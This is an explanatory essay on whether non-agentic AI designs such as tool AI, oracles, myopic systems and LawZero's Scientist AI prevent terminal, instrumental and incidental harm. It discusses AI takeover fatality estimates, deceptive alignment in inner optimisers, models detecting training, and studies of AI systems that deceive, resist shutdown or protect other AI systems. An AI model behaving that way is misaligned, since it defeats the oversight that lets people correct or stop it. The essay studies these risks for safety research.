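# Do non-agentic AI designs prevent terminal, instrumental and incidental harm?

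## Three routes from an AI system to catastrophe

Proposals for non-agentic AI aim to build powerful AI that answers questions, makes predictions or gives advice without pursuing goals of its own. An agent, in this context, chooses its outputs because of the outcomes it expects them to bring about. A chess program, unlike a thermometer, is an agent, though only within the game. The proposals respond to many AI researchers' worry that a very capable agent whose goals differ from those of its makers could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. If agency is the source of the danger, building AI without it might remove the danger and keep much of the benefit.

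Three designs recur in the literature. A tool AI computes an answer or a plan and leaves every action to a person. An oracle only outputs answers to questions. A myopic system learns to do well on the present step or episode and gives no weight to anything later.

The best-known current advocate of non-agentic AI is Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) traces the severe risks to the combination of agency with superhuman ability, and proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) locates the root cause in "learned implicit agency", goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. In September 2026 Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to fund this work at LawZero, Bengio's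 organisation in Montreal (LawZero, 2026). An AI system might lead to catastrophe in more than one way, and whether non-agentic designs can prevent it depends on which way is involved.

### How a system comes to have goals

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it by running a procedure that changes those numbers little by little so that the outputs score better on some measure, rather than by writing rules for its behaviour.

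In the September 2026 essay *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio divides the training of today's leading models into two stages. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to imitate what people write. The second is reinforcement learning, or training by reward, which resembles animal training. The model produces some behaviour, a person or a program judges it, and the procedure adjusts the network to make behaviour judged good more likely and behaviour judged bad less likely. Developers use reward to train models to reason their way to checkable answers, complete tasks with software tools, and behave in ways human raters approve of.

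The system receives rewards only during training, but afterwards it still behaves as if rewards were coming. Researchers call it goal-seeking because training teaches it to predict the effects of its actions and choose those that achieve certain goals. These goals may be vague and unstated, such as pleasing the raters, which a system can do by flattering or deceiving them. Pretraining adds more goals because the model imitates text written by people with their own aims. Bengio cautions that "seek" and "try" are shorthand for a mechanism, as when we say a plant seeks sunlight, and that the argument doesn't require machines to have experiences. The same applies to "want" and "value" when they describe machines.

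Decision theorists distinguish terminal goals, which an agent cares about for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which matter only because they help achieve something else. For example, people generally manufacture plastic because it is useful, not for its own sake. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines three AI systems with deliberately silly terminal goals: calculating digits of pi, filling the universe with diamond, and keeping its own reward button pressed. Factories would help all three, because factories can make computers, diamonds, or walls and weapons to guard a button. Staying in operation would also help all three. A robot sent for coffee would avoid an oncoming truck even if it had no fear of death, because it couldn't deliver the coffee if it were crushed. The same robot would sacrifice itself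 if that were the surest way to get the coffee delivered.

A system pursues instrumental goals only because they serve a terminal goal, so a system with no terminal goal has no reason to acquire factories or power, or to preserve itself. This explains much of the appeal of non-agentic designs.

### Harm as an end, as a means and as a by-product

Terminal harm is harm the system values for its own sake. Training might leave a system with a preference for a world without people, and the system would then kill them to get it. Instrumental harm is harm the system causes because it serves another aim, as when the coffee robot knocks down a person who is reaching for its off switch. Incidental harm is a side effect that is neither an end nor a means for the system or its users. The machine that calculates pi might build so many factories that their waste heat ruins the harvest.

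*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives a test that sharpens the last distinction. On this account, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good to the agent once it was guaranteed to produce that outcome too. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob intended to get the money, because he would not have lit the fire if he had been guaranteed the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still have lit the fire if the car had been certain to burn anyway.

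Incidental harm need not be accidental or unforeseen, since Bob knew that the car would burn. Lawyers call near-certain side effects like this "indirect intent", but Ward and colleagues deliberately leave them out of their definition. Their definition also allows for mixed motives. A donor may give to charity to help people, impress friends and save tax, when no single reason would have been enough. Under the refined test, the intended outcomes are the smallest set that together account for the choice, so all three count as intended.

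Ends and means both pass the test, but only an end would still matter to the agent if everything it leads to were already secure. The coffee robot harms people as a means, because it would have no reason to hurt anyone if nobody could switch it off.

By this test, a system that selects none of its outputs for their expected outcomes intends nothing, so by definition it cannot cause terminal or instrumental harm. Whether anyone can build such a system, and know that they have, is a hard empirical question. Even if they succeed, the system could still cause incidental harm, because a system without intentions can have side effects.

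### What each route might contribute

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research comes closest to estimating the relative size of the three routes, in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He assumes that misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that go badly against their developers' intentions, have seized effectively all power, and gives three main reasons people might then die. Killing people may help the systems take over or keep power afterwards. The industrial expansion that follows may kill people as a by-product, for example by boiling the oceans or stripping the biosphere for energy and material. The systems may also actively want people dead, or want to alter them so drastically that it amounts to death. These reasons correspond closely to instrumental, incidental and terminal harm, in that order.

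Greenblatt's guesses for extinction, in the same order, are about 5%, 15% and 4%. He gives the 5% on the assumption that industrial expansion has not already caused extinction, so it applies to the remaining 85% of cases and adds roughly four percentage points. The total is about 23%, which he rounds to "around 25%". Including outcomes short of extinction, he expects about half of all living people to die. All of these figures are conditional on a takeover. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

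Greenblatt's reasoning for the 15% starts from how little systems with that much power would give up by keeping humans alive. He thinks it would probably delay their expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Very slight concern for human survival would therefore be enough to spare people, and he puts the chance of at least that much concern at perhaps 85%. He then subtracts for cases in which slight concern doesn't help, such as a race between rival AI systems in which none can risk the delay.

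One reader of the LessWrong copy of the notes objected that a system that cares slightly about humans would not necessarily spend a small share of its resources on them. Somebody who values peaches at five dollars and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending one per cent of the fruit budget on apples. A billionth of the reachable universe could still be a whole galaxy, and a system that cares faintly about humans may prefer the galaxy. Greenblatt answered that by slight concern he means a willingness to make small sacrifices in the decisions that actually arise, and that people show this all the time. The reader doubted that people's behavior is a good guide to machines trained by reward, and nobody has evidence that would settle the disagreement.

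Informed people also disagree about which route is the largest. Commenting on an earlier essay by Nate Soares, *But why would the AI kill us?*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that pure indifference could cause human extinction but was a less likely cause than three others: conflict between powerful AI systems, killing by weak systems in the course of a takeover, and preferences that happen to be incompatible with human survival. Greenblatt gives by-product deaths the largest share. The ranking is too unsettled to rely on. In all these accounts, though, the killing starts with machines that pursue aims, even when the deaths are unintended.

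### Where the boundaries run

Suppose a system dismantles a city for steel and copper to use in whatever it is building, and the residents die. Their deaths are incidental harm, however certain and however large, because an empty city would have served the system just as well. It would leave the city alone if it were promised the same materials from elsewhere, but a promise that the residents would die anyway would not change its plans.

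In a variant of this case, the system also uses the residents' bodies. Soares quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, as saying that to an indifferent AI "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". It seems perverse to call the resulting death a side effect, because taking a living person apart for atoms necessarily kills them, even though strictly speaking only the atoms are useful to the system.

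Moral philosophers call this difficulty the problem of closeness. It arises for the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing a harm as a foreseen side effect can be permissible even when causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. In the stock example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, one bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will, while another hits a military target, certain that just as many civilians will die. The distinction is clear there, but in other cases the harm is so close to the means that philosophers have not agreed on how to separate them. Warren Quinn proposed asking instead whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something to further its purpose through their involvement. By that standard, people whose bodies are used for atoms are harmed as a means, but the residents of the dismantled city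 are not, because the system has no use for them.

Quinn's distinction is useful for machines too, apart from any question of blame, because the type of harm predicts what would prevent it. If the city were evacuated, the first system would harm nobody, but the second would have a reason to follow the refugees. Greenblatt's notes support this: a very slight concern for people could be enough to stop deaths from industrial expansion, but is unlikely to do much to prevent killing that helps a takeover or that the system actively wants.

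A single project can also shift from one type of harm to another. John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt, objects that people would fight back as the oceans boiled, which would give a system that had been killing them by neglect a motive to exterminate them. Levin therefore expects few outcomes between light casualties and near-total death, and puts expected fatalities at around 89%, again conditional on takeover, against Greenblatt's 50%. The objection is strongest where people can still resist. In Greenblatt's scenario, the machines have effectively all power from the start, so they would have little reason to kill people who pose no threat. Still, Levin is right that harm that starts as incidental may not stay incidental.

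### When the system does not act

All the by-product deaths in Greenblatt's estimate come from machines that run an industry. A system that only answers questions doesn't do this, so his 15% is not an estimate of the risk that would remain with a non-agentic design. That risk might be far smaller, but there is no reason to expect it to be zero, because people can carry out the activity whose side effects cause the harm.

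Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort scenarios of near-total human death by whether anyone intended to kill, and their unintentional scenario shows how far side effects could go. Robots take over most work and most consumption. In one region after another, farmland earns more under solar panels and machine infrastructure than under crops. Food runs short, pollution that does not trouble machines builds up, and most of the remaining humans starve. (Some rise in violent protest and the machines kill them "as pests", so even this scenario slides towards deliberate killing in the way Levin describes.)

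The robots in that story hold jobs, legal rights and political office, which makes them agents by any standard. Part of the mechanism still works without them. Suppose a planning system does nothing except tell landowners which use of a given field will earn the most, and it is always right. Thousands of landowners ask, and each of them leases to a solar company. No one asks what will happen to the food supply if everybody does the same. No landowner aims for the resulting shortage or benefits from it, and they would all still lease if they were told it was coming regardless.

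The second route is a wrong answer that people act on. If a system underestimates the toxicity of a new compound, the damage begins only when a manufacturer trusts the estimate and sells the product. If someone uses the system to poison people deliberately, that is misuse, because a person intends the harm. In both cases human decisions determine the pace and scale of the harm. That is an advantage over the dismantled city, because people can change course once they see the damage, and no machine has a goal that would lead it to stop them. This advantage is smaller when the damage shows late, or when each person who contributes to it sees only a harmless fraction.

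Bengio and colleagues, who designed the Scientist AI, acknowledge this gap. Their 2026 safety argument covers harms that would require many coordinated errors, a pattern that would suggest a hidden goal. It excludes misuse and uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They also leave open whether the system's training data would contain enough information for it to recognise the relevant hazards.

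## What makes a design non-agentic, and the argument that this makes it safe

Many proposals for non-agentic AI involve systems that plan well but cannot carry out their plans. These systems are hard to classify because whether they count as agents depends partly on whether agency requires the power to act.

### Two accounts of agency

In the 2025 paper that proposed the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues start from decision theory, where a rational agent acts as if it had beliefs and preferences and always took the action it expected to satisfy those preferences best. Real systems only approximate this, so they break agency into three "pillars", all of which an agent has to some degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system and the freedom they give it to change things. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. Intelligence covers knowledge,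 learning and reasoning.

The paper's examples show that the second pillar, goal-directedness, can depend on small differences in training. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. An image classifier is not goal-directed if it is trained only to give accurate probabilities, but it has a preference if the programmers give one class double weight. A language model that has only learned to imitate human text has no goals by this standard, but later training with human ratings typically gives it some.

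A preference in this sense need not be about the world. A program that reads medical scans and gives tumours double weight would flag the same scans if nobody opened its reports. It is biased towards the tumour label but doesn't choose its outputs for their effects, so it counts as goal-directed by Bengio's test but not as an agent by the narrower one.

Bengio and colleagues claim that a system needs all three pillars to pose the dangers they describe, and that removing any one would address most kinds of loss of control. Their design removes two, for redundancy. The Scientist AI would have no goals, and its only actions would be to compute probabilities for answers. It would keep its general intelligence, which they regard as the source of its usefulness.

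Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, also names three conditions, but they divide the subject differently:

- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning:** it makes and executes plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
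- **Strategic awareness:** the model it plans with is good enough to show what gaining or keeping power over people would lead to. Such a system could work out what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people switching it off, about as well as a person could.

Agentic planning is the only condition about whether a system is an agent, while the others identify which agents could do enormous damage. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, counts as an agentic planner, but its model of the world covers only the Go board.

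The two accounts agree that goals matter to agency but disagree about the power to act. For Bengio and colleagues, taking away a system's affordances makes it less of an agent. Carlsmith doesn't require any particular set of opportunities for action, and notes that a system that can only answer questions may be an agent. For example, Carlsmith would count a question-answering system as an agent if it planned the wording of its replies to raise its owner's share price. On Bengio and colleagues' three-pillar account, the same system might be a weak agent because it can only reply, although replies are a considerable affordance if millions of people act on them.

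Carlsmith also doesn't count some systems that look like agentic planners. If someone gives a language model a document that introduces an excellent business plan, the model will write a plan. It isn't an agentic planner unless it chose those words to promote an objective of its own. An observer may not be able to tell whether it did, because the text could be the same either way.

### What tools, oracles and myopic systems leave out

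Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of the AI safety organisation that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. The relevant passage was reposted by a reader as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. His example is Google Maps, which scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. Tricking the driver would serve no purpose, because the program has no overall quantity to increase.

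Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents by what they do after a calculation. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. An agent then executes the action, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person, including what the action is, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions scored well. The tool also takes its data as fixed. If more data would help, it can explain why and recommend collecting them, but it doesn't collect them itself.

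Karnofsky considered it a category error to describe a tool AI as wanting anything. He expected tools to be the default form of advanced AI, but in 2023 a contributor to *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* observed that developers were turning text generators into agents as fast as possible.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. This definition restricts the system's outputs but not its internal workings. Their starting worry is a superintelligence with flawed goals, and much of the paper examines ways to control an oracle, which suggests that an oracle can have goals. Karnofsky objected to comparing tools with oracles for this reason. The oracles he had read about were either hostile systems trapped in a box or systems carefully designed to "wish"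 to answer helpfully, and he thought a tool was neither.

The myopic system comes from a later discussion. Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*, described a myopic agent as one that considers only how best to answer the question in front of it and ignores long-term consequences. (Corrigibility is a system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down.)

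The idea has a simple mathematical form. An agent trained by reward usually aims for a weighted sum of present and future rewards:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ is the reward for the next, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts for about 7.3. If γ is 0, only r₀ counts. *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021) calls an agent with γ at zero "time-limited myopic" and gives the example of an agent that learns to imitate a person. The agent could make the person's later behaviour easier to imitate by handing them a simple plan. A myopic agent wouldn't do this if it meant imitating badly now, because it gains nothing from an easier task later.

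The agent still has a goal, r₀. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes myopic goals as concerned with the state of the world at most one step ahead, and finds that they often make a system corrigible at some cost in performance. LessWrong's summary of the topic (2020) lists a lack of instrumental incentives among the possible benefits of myopia. That is too strong unless it means only incentives that reach beyond the present step. A sales program rewarded only if the present customer buys would have no incentive to gather power for next year, but it might have a strong incentive to lie to that customer.

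A tool cannot act, an oracle can only give answers, and a myopic system does not pursue later outcomes. These restrictions are independent, and none of them by definition rules out having goals. An oracle could choose its answers to serve a plan lasting decades, and a myopic agent could control a robot arm. Karnofsky made the further claim that nothing in a tool's instructions amounts to a motive, so his tools have no goals.

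### How a tool explains its plan

Yudkowsky challenged that further claim in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), where he treated the tool as a kind of oracle that answers with plans. In an earlier exchange with Jaan Tallinn, Karnofsky had sketched the tool as a short computer program. It would work out from the user's request what to maximise, predict and score the outcome of every possible action, and report the action with the highest score. Yudkowsky pointed to four parts that nobody knew how to build: understanding what the user wants, modelling the world, finding good plans without checking every possibility, and explaining the result to the user.

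Whether the tool is an agent depends most on how it explains its output. A driver can judge a route at a glance, but a chess computer's full explanation of why a pawn has to move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner proposes a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, people may not even be able to confirm that the protein folds as predicted. A planner that goes far beyond human understanding therefore needs a standard for selecting what to show. Under one standard Yudkowsky considered, the planner would model the user, predict how well the user's beliefs would match reality after each possible explanation, and choose its words for that effect on the user.

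Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter to show how that could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that the patient will inevitably die soon and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient then commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost and makes the patient's belief accurate. Other standards have other faults. A system that scores explanations by how good the eventual outcome is may choose a falsehood that leads the user to act well, and one that scores them by the user's happiness has a reason to talk the user into taking drugs.

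Yudkowsky did not say that any particular one of these failures was certain, and they don't affect every tool. A reader of Karnofsky's passage pointed out that much depends on how the program predicts an action's consequences. It can calculate what would happen if people carried out the action, in which case it ranks plans without accounting for its own influence on whether anyone follows them. Or it can calculate what would happen if it recommended the action, in which case it ranks its own outputs by what they would cause, as an agent does.

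In a program that people write by hand, this difference might be only a line or two of code. Karnofsky's argument relied on programmers being able to separate calculating an action from executing it, and he acknowledged that this might be impossible on some paths to advanced AI, such as copying a human mind as a black box. Today's neural networks raise the same difficulty. Developers can refuse to connect a network to anything that executes its plans, but they can't tell by inspecting it which of the two suppositions it uses.

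### Four borderline cases

A navigation app is a tool, and on questions about routes it is also an oracle. It scores each route by assuming the driver takes it, so it would show the same route to a driver who always ignored its advice. If the company wanted to reduce congestion across a city, it could make the app predict how thousands of drivers would respond to each suggestion and show each of them whatever would leave the roads clearest. The app would then choose its outputs for their effects, even though the screen would look the same and drivers would still do all the driving. Carlsmith counts various self-driving cars as agentic planners and notes that part of their planning resembles Google Maps, so the same route-finder can be part of a tool on a phone or an agent in a car.

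Karnofsky lists the chess engine Rybka among the programs that people can use as tools, while Bengio and colleagues call a chess AI goal-directed, and Carlsmith calls AlphaZero, which plays chess among other games, an agentic planner. These descriptions are compatible, because an engine that searches for winning moves can either play them or show them to an analyst. It is harmless in both modes because its model doesn't represent the opponent's body, the power supply or the tournament hall. The good safety record of chess engines is therefore weak evidence that tools are safe, and an engine whose model included the power supply would be a much better test.

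A text predictor can produce text that expresses goals without having those goals itself. If a language model fresh from pretraining is given the opening of a speech in which a courtier plots to poison a king, it will continue with a plausible and possibly good plot. It selects each word because such words tend to come next, and it would select the same words if nobody were ever going to read them. The model is a tool, since it leaves every action to people, but it is an unusual oracle, because a plotter's speech doesn't answer a question about the world. By contrast, the Predictor, the question-answering part of the Scientist AI, would estimate the probability that a statement is true. Bengio and colleagues point out that people can still use a text predictor in a goal-directed way. Software puts a set of goals into the input at each turn, and the model supplies what a person with those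 goals would probably have written. If the software also acts on the output, the courtier's aims begin to affect events, even though the model has no aims of its own.

A planner whose plans people always follow raises the opposite problem. A port director might approve every plan the system prints, at first after reading it carefully and later without reading it. The system is still a tool by Karnofsky's definition, but in practice its affordances have grown to match the director's. One reader of *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* suggested that, in the extreme case, people who follow large and complicated plans without understanding them could take over the world without knowing it.

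Suppose the director asks for the quickest way to end a dock strike, and the highest-scoring plan cuts off the water supply to the strikers' housing. The system has no stake in the strike and did not consider the director's habit of approving everything. But the plan works by making people thirsty, so the harm is not a side effect. Karnofsky's safeguard is the summary, which sets out the intermediate outcomes and the alternatives so that somebody can reject the plan, but it only helps if somebody reads it. Yudkowsky admitted that he had made little progress in saying precisely what people gain when a human has to approve a machine's suggestions.

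### The argument in five premises

The case that non-agentic systems are safe can be set out in five premises:

1. Terminal harm requires a system that values some outcome.
2. Instrumental harm requires a system that selects its outputs for their effects.
3. A non-agentic system does neither.
4. It continues to do neither when people put it to use.
5. Incidental harm requires neither.

The first two premises follow from the definitions of terminal and instrumental harm.

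The third is also true by definition if "non-agentic" simply means a system without goals. As a claim about an actual machine, it needs evidence beyond the machine being a tool, an oracle or a myopic system. One reason for optimism, from Bengio and colleagues, is that a system needs some persistent state to keep track of a goal, so a model that remembers nothing from one question to the next lacks the most obvious place to keep one. However, a trained network's weights stay the same between questions, and they could store a preference.

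The dock strike challenges this premise in a different way, because a tool that searches for plans does select them by what would happen if somebody carried them out. A defender can reply that the system didn't print the plan in order to make anything happen, and that the director, who never read it, didn't intend to make anyone thirsty. This reply saves the premise, but the harm to the strikers then counts as incidental, even though the search picked the plan because that harm would be effective. Most side effects are harmful only by chance, whereas a powerful planner may be very good at finding harms that work. An oracle that only estimates whether statements are true has less of this problem, because it doesn't search for plans.

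Bengio and colleagues themselves describe how the fourth premise could fail. A user could repeatedly ask the Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal and have other software carry out the answers. They note that a user might turn the system into an agent this way without meaning to.

Even if the first four premises hold, the argument rules out only terminal and instrumental harm. The system could still cause incidental harm, because the fifth premise means that such harm doesn't depend on anything the design has removed. For example, the system whose correct advice led landowners to replace crops with solar panels didn't need goals to give that advice. People could also misuse a non-agentic system, and Bengio and colleagues give designing biological weapons and writing tailored propaganda as examples.

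Defenders of tool AI usually claim only that it avoids a particular class of risks. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines asking a language model for a cheap fusion generator that he could build in his garage. The design works, and he shares it online without thinking to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb, which it could. Wentworth concludes that tool AI is not inherently safe. Rohin Shah, another researcher, replied that nothing is inherently safe, and that a knife is a tool but nobody would give one to a baby. According to Shah, the usual argument is that a tool would avoid that class of risks because it isn't optimising at all, and so wouldn't be optimising against humans. He thought it unclear whether even that argument works.

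Shah's wording needs correcting to cover Karnofsky's tool, which does optimise when it looks for the best action. But the tool has no reason to optimise its reports against the people who read them, and that is still valuable. Carlsmith draws a comparison with radioactive contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't work against the people containing it. He finds it much harder to see why, if an AI system doesn't seek power, people would fail to notice and correct the problem before it threatened humanity's future.

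With Wentworth's generator, though, people might not notice the danger until the design was in wide use, and by then nobody could withdraw it.

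## Whether a system trained only to predict can acquire goals

The premise that a non-agentic system has no goals seems most secure when the system is trained only to predict. Training then rewards the network only for giving high probability to what actually comes next, not for winning, selling or pleasing anyone. The network might still acquire goals from its training text, which is full of people who want things. A network that learns to continue their sentences may learn to act as they would. Training might also produce a process inside the network that pursues its own aim, because networks with such a process happen to predict well.

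### Goals learned by imitation

A language model that continues a plotter's speech doesn't share the plotter's aims, but this matters less once people use the model as an assistant. Suppose a prompt says that an AI system's operators will switch it off once its backup is complete, and then an operator asks the system whether the backup is complete. If AI characters in the training text tend to lie to keep running, the model will predict a lie. It would write the same lie if there were no operators and no switch, because it responds to the situation in the text. But if the text added that the system would keep running whatever it answered, the character would have no reason to lie, and the model would probably predict a truthful answer. Changing its answer in this way is how something with a goal behaves, under the test for intention that Ward and colleagues proposed. Prompts usually describe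 the situation a system is really in, so an imitated wish to keep running could do the same damage as a real one.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, measured how much the training text matters. They trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, on about 550 billion word fragments. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with hostile non-human minds such as the computer HAL 9000. The other two learned from ordinary text mixed with about 1% machine-written documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

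The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two options. The misaligned option always served some aim that many goals have in common, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The added documents covered about two thirds of the scenarios, and the rest tested whether any effect carried over. These are the rates at which the models chose the misaligned option:

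| Training text | Scenarios the added documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Random choice would pick the misaligned option half the time, so a rate of 45% is not evidence of a strong drive for self-preservation. The stories of bad behaviour raised the rate only slightly, and not at all in scenarios they didn't cover. The reductions are more informative. Removing text about AI lowered the rate, and adding examples of good behaviour lowered it far more, even in unfamiliar scenarios. Much of this improvement remained after Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training as chat assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of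 the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one at that stage, so bad examples do not consistently make a model choose worse.

The experiment measures how a network predicts an AI assistant will behave. It supports the claim that drives in the training text can appear in a system's outputs, but it doesn't show that the network has any goals apart from those of the character it plays. *AI Safety* (2026) offers imitation as a possible explanation for "peer preservation", in which AI systems break safety rules to protect other AI systems. Protecting other systems doesn't help with the user's task, so it's reasonable to guess that the drive was copied from people.

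### Inner optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes the other route by comparing training to evolution, which selected our ancestors only for leaving descendants but produced people who want many other things. Training that selects only for accuracy might likewise produce an inner optimiser, a search within the network for outputs that serve some objective. That objective could be something other than accuracy, as long as pursuing it led to accurate outputs on the training data.

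Search can help a network make better predictions. Working out which moves are good helps it predict a grandmaster's next move, and working out how to win a battle helps it predict a general's orders. A network that can do this contains a planner, which it applies to the goals of whoever it is predicting. The network becomes a worrying inner optimiser only if the search also selects the network's own answers for the effects they would have.

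A network that forecasts harvests might contain a process that favours high grain prices. If the process skewed the forecasts to raise prices during training, training would adjust the weights until the skewing stopped. The process could survive by forecasting accurately throughout training and skewing the forecasts only afterwards. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls this deceptive alignment. The process would need some way to tell training from use.

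Damiano Fornasiere, Mirko Bronzi and colleagues at LawZero disturbed the internal activity of language models while the models processed a particular sentence, either by blanking out part of that activity or by adding random noise. When asked which sentence was affected, the models could often answer perfectly. Developers have long blanked out activity during training to make networks more robust, so the researchers raise the possibility that models could detect when they are in training. However, using a disturbance to deceive would take much more than detecting it when asked.

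There is much less direct evidence of inner optimisers in pure predictors. In their 2026 safety argument, Bengio and colleagues cite studies of language models that deceived people, resisted shutdown or changed their behaviour when they detected a test. Those models were mostly assistants and agents whose training also included rewards. The studies therefore support the claim that goals can arise without being designed, but they can't separate the effects of prediction and reward, so inner optimisers remain a hypothesis for networks trained only to predict.

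### The design of the Scientist AI Predictor

Bengio and colleagues offer the most developed reply to both worries. They want a network that imitates nobody, whereas Tice and colleagues would give a network better characters to imitate. Bengio and colleagues' Predictor would only assign probabilities to statements. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it assigns a probability of 0.05 to the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

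Before training, software would rewrite every source into statements that are either true or false. It would record direct measurements, the results of running code and proven theorems as facts. It would record almost everything else as a claim somebody made, with the speaker, place and date. For example, it can be a fact that a certain person said "Red is the best color," even though the claim itself isn't a fact. A threat in the training text would thus be evidence about whoever made it, rather than a pattern for the network to continue.

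A second component, the Explainer, would propose hidden facts that might account for each record. If a record is that someone claimed X, the proposals must include X itself, and the Predictor must give X a probability. One fact can account for many records. For example, a compound's toxicity could explain a laboratory report, a warning label and a lawsuit. The designers expect the Predictor to learn about the world that produced the text because that is the simplest way to explain the text.

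The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a starting assumption (the prior) and the data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in ten compounds in a family is toxic, and that a newspaper would call a compound toxic 80% of the time if it were toxic and 10% of the time if it weren't. If the newspaper calls a compound toxic, the probability that it is toxic is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%. The manufacturer's assurance that the compound is safe wouldn't change this probability if the manufacturer would say so whether or not it was true.

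A given prior and set of data determine the posterior probability, regardless of who asks for it or how they'll use it. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if it approximates this probability and doesn't adjust its answer to bring about some effect. An honest Predictor can still be wrong if it has poor data or too little computing power.

Training also has to be consequence-invariant, which means that it never favours a Predictor for the effects of its answers. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who forecasts the World Cup. The player could ensure the forecast is right by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. Scoring forecasts on the final result would reward this trick, but scoring the Predictor against a fixed set of past records would not. The rule also forbids developers from choosing between saved versions of the network by comparing how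 their forecasts turned out after release, although developers may add the outcomes to the data for a later training run.

The formal version of the rule relies on symmetry. For example, a counter might move one step left or right each turn, with a published forecast of a move to the right making that move more likely. A Predictor that treats left and right symmetrically can't drive the counter towards +5 from any starting point, because it would have to drive it equally towards −5. But Bengio and colleagues point out that the symmetry would not stop a Predictor from drawing the counter back to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. They require the symmetry only of the training process, since individual networks will violate it through ordinary errors, and they admit that the symmetry is hard to test from the outside.

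The Predictor would have no memory between queries, but its weights could still encode a preference. The surrounding software may also give the Predictor a history of earlier queries when checking for possible harm, which would partly make up for the missing memory.

### A guardrail that relies on the same Predictor

The surrounding software would decide whether to release each answer. It would ask the Predictor how likely a specified harm is if the answer goes out, and how likely it is if the system abstains. It would then compare the two in log-odds, where the odds are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm:

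Δ = ln(odds of harm if released) − ln(odds of harm if withheld)

If Δ reaches a threshold α that the designers have chosen, the user sees only the word "noprediction".

LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance of success and a 30% chance that releasing the 55% figure would lead to harm. LawZero doesn't give the chance of harm if the Predictor abstains. If it were 1%, releasing the figure would raise the odds of harm from 1:99 to 3:7, a factor of about 42, and Δ would be about 3.7. Any threshold below that would block the answer.

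The comparison assumes that it is safer for the system not to answer. But a hospital that asks which antidote a poisoned patient can tolerate may be worse off without an answer, and the designers say such cases need separate analysis.

The guardrail makes the complete system sensitive to consequences, but through a criterion that people have written down and can inspect. It also makes the Predictor check its own answers. If the Predictor underestimates harm, the guardrail will let harmful answers through, so the safety argument depends on showing that training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that underestimates harm in a dangerous way.

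### A bound on dangerous Predictors

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail, rather than using a system that always abstains, would raise the log-odds of a harmful event by more than a set limit over the whole period of use. The designers specify the event, such as people losing the ability to inspect, retrain or shut down the system.

They then sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the weights are still random. C_bad is the most that training can multiply that share within a band. At every step of training:

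probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

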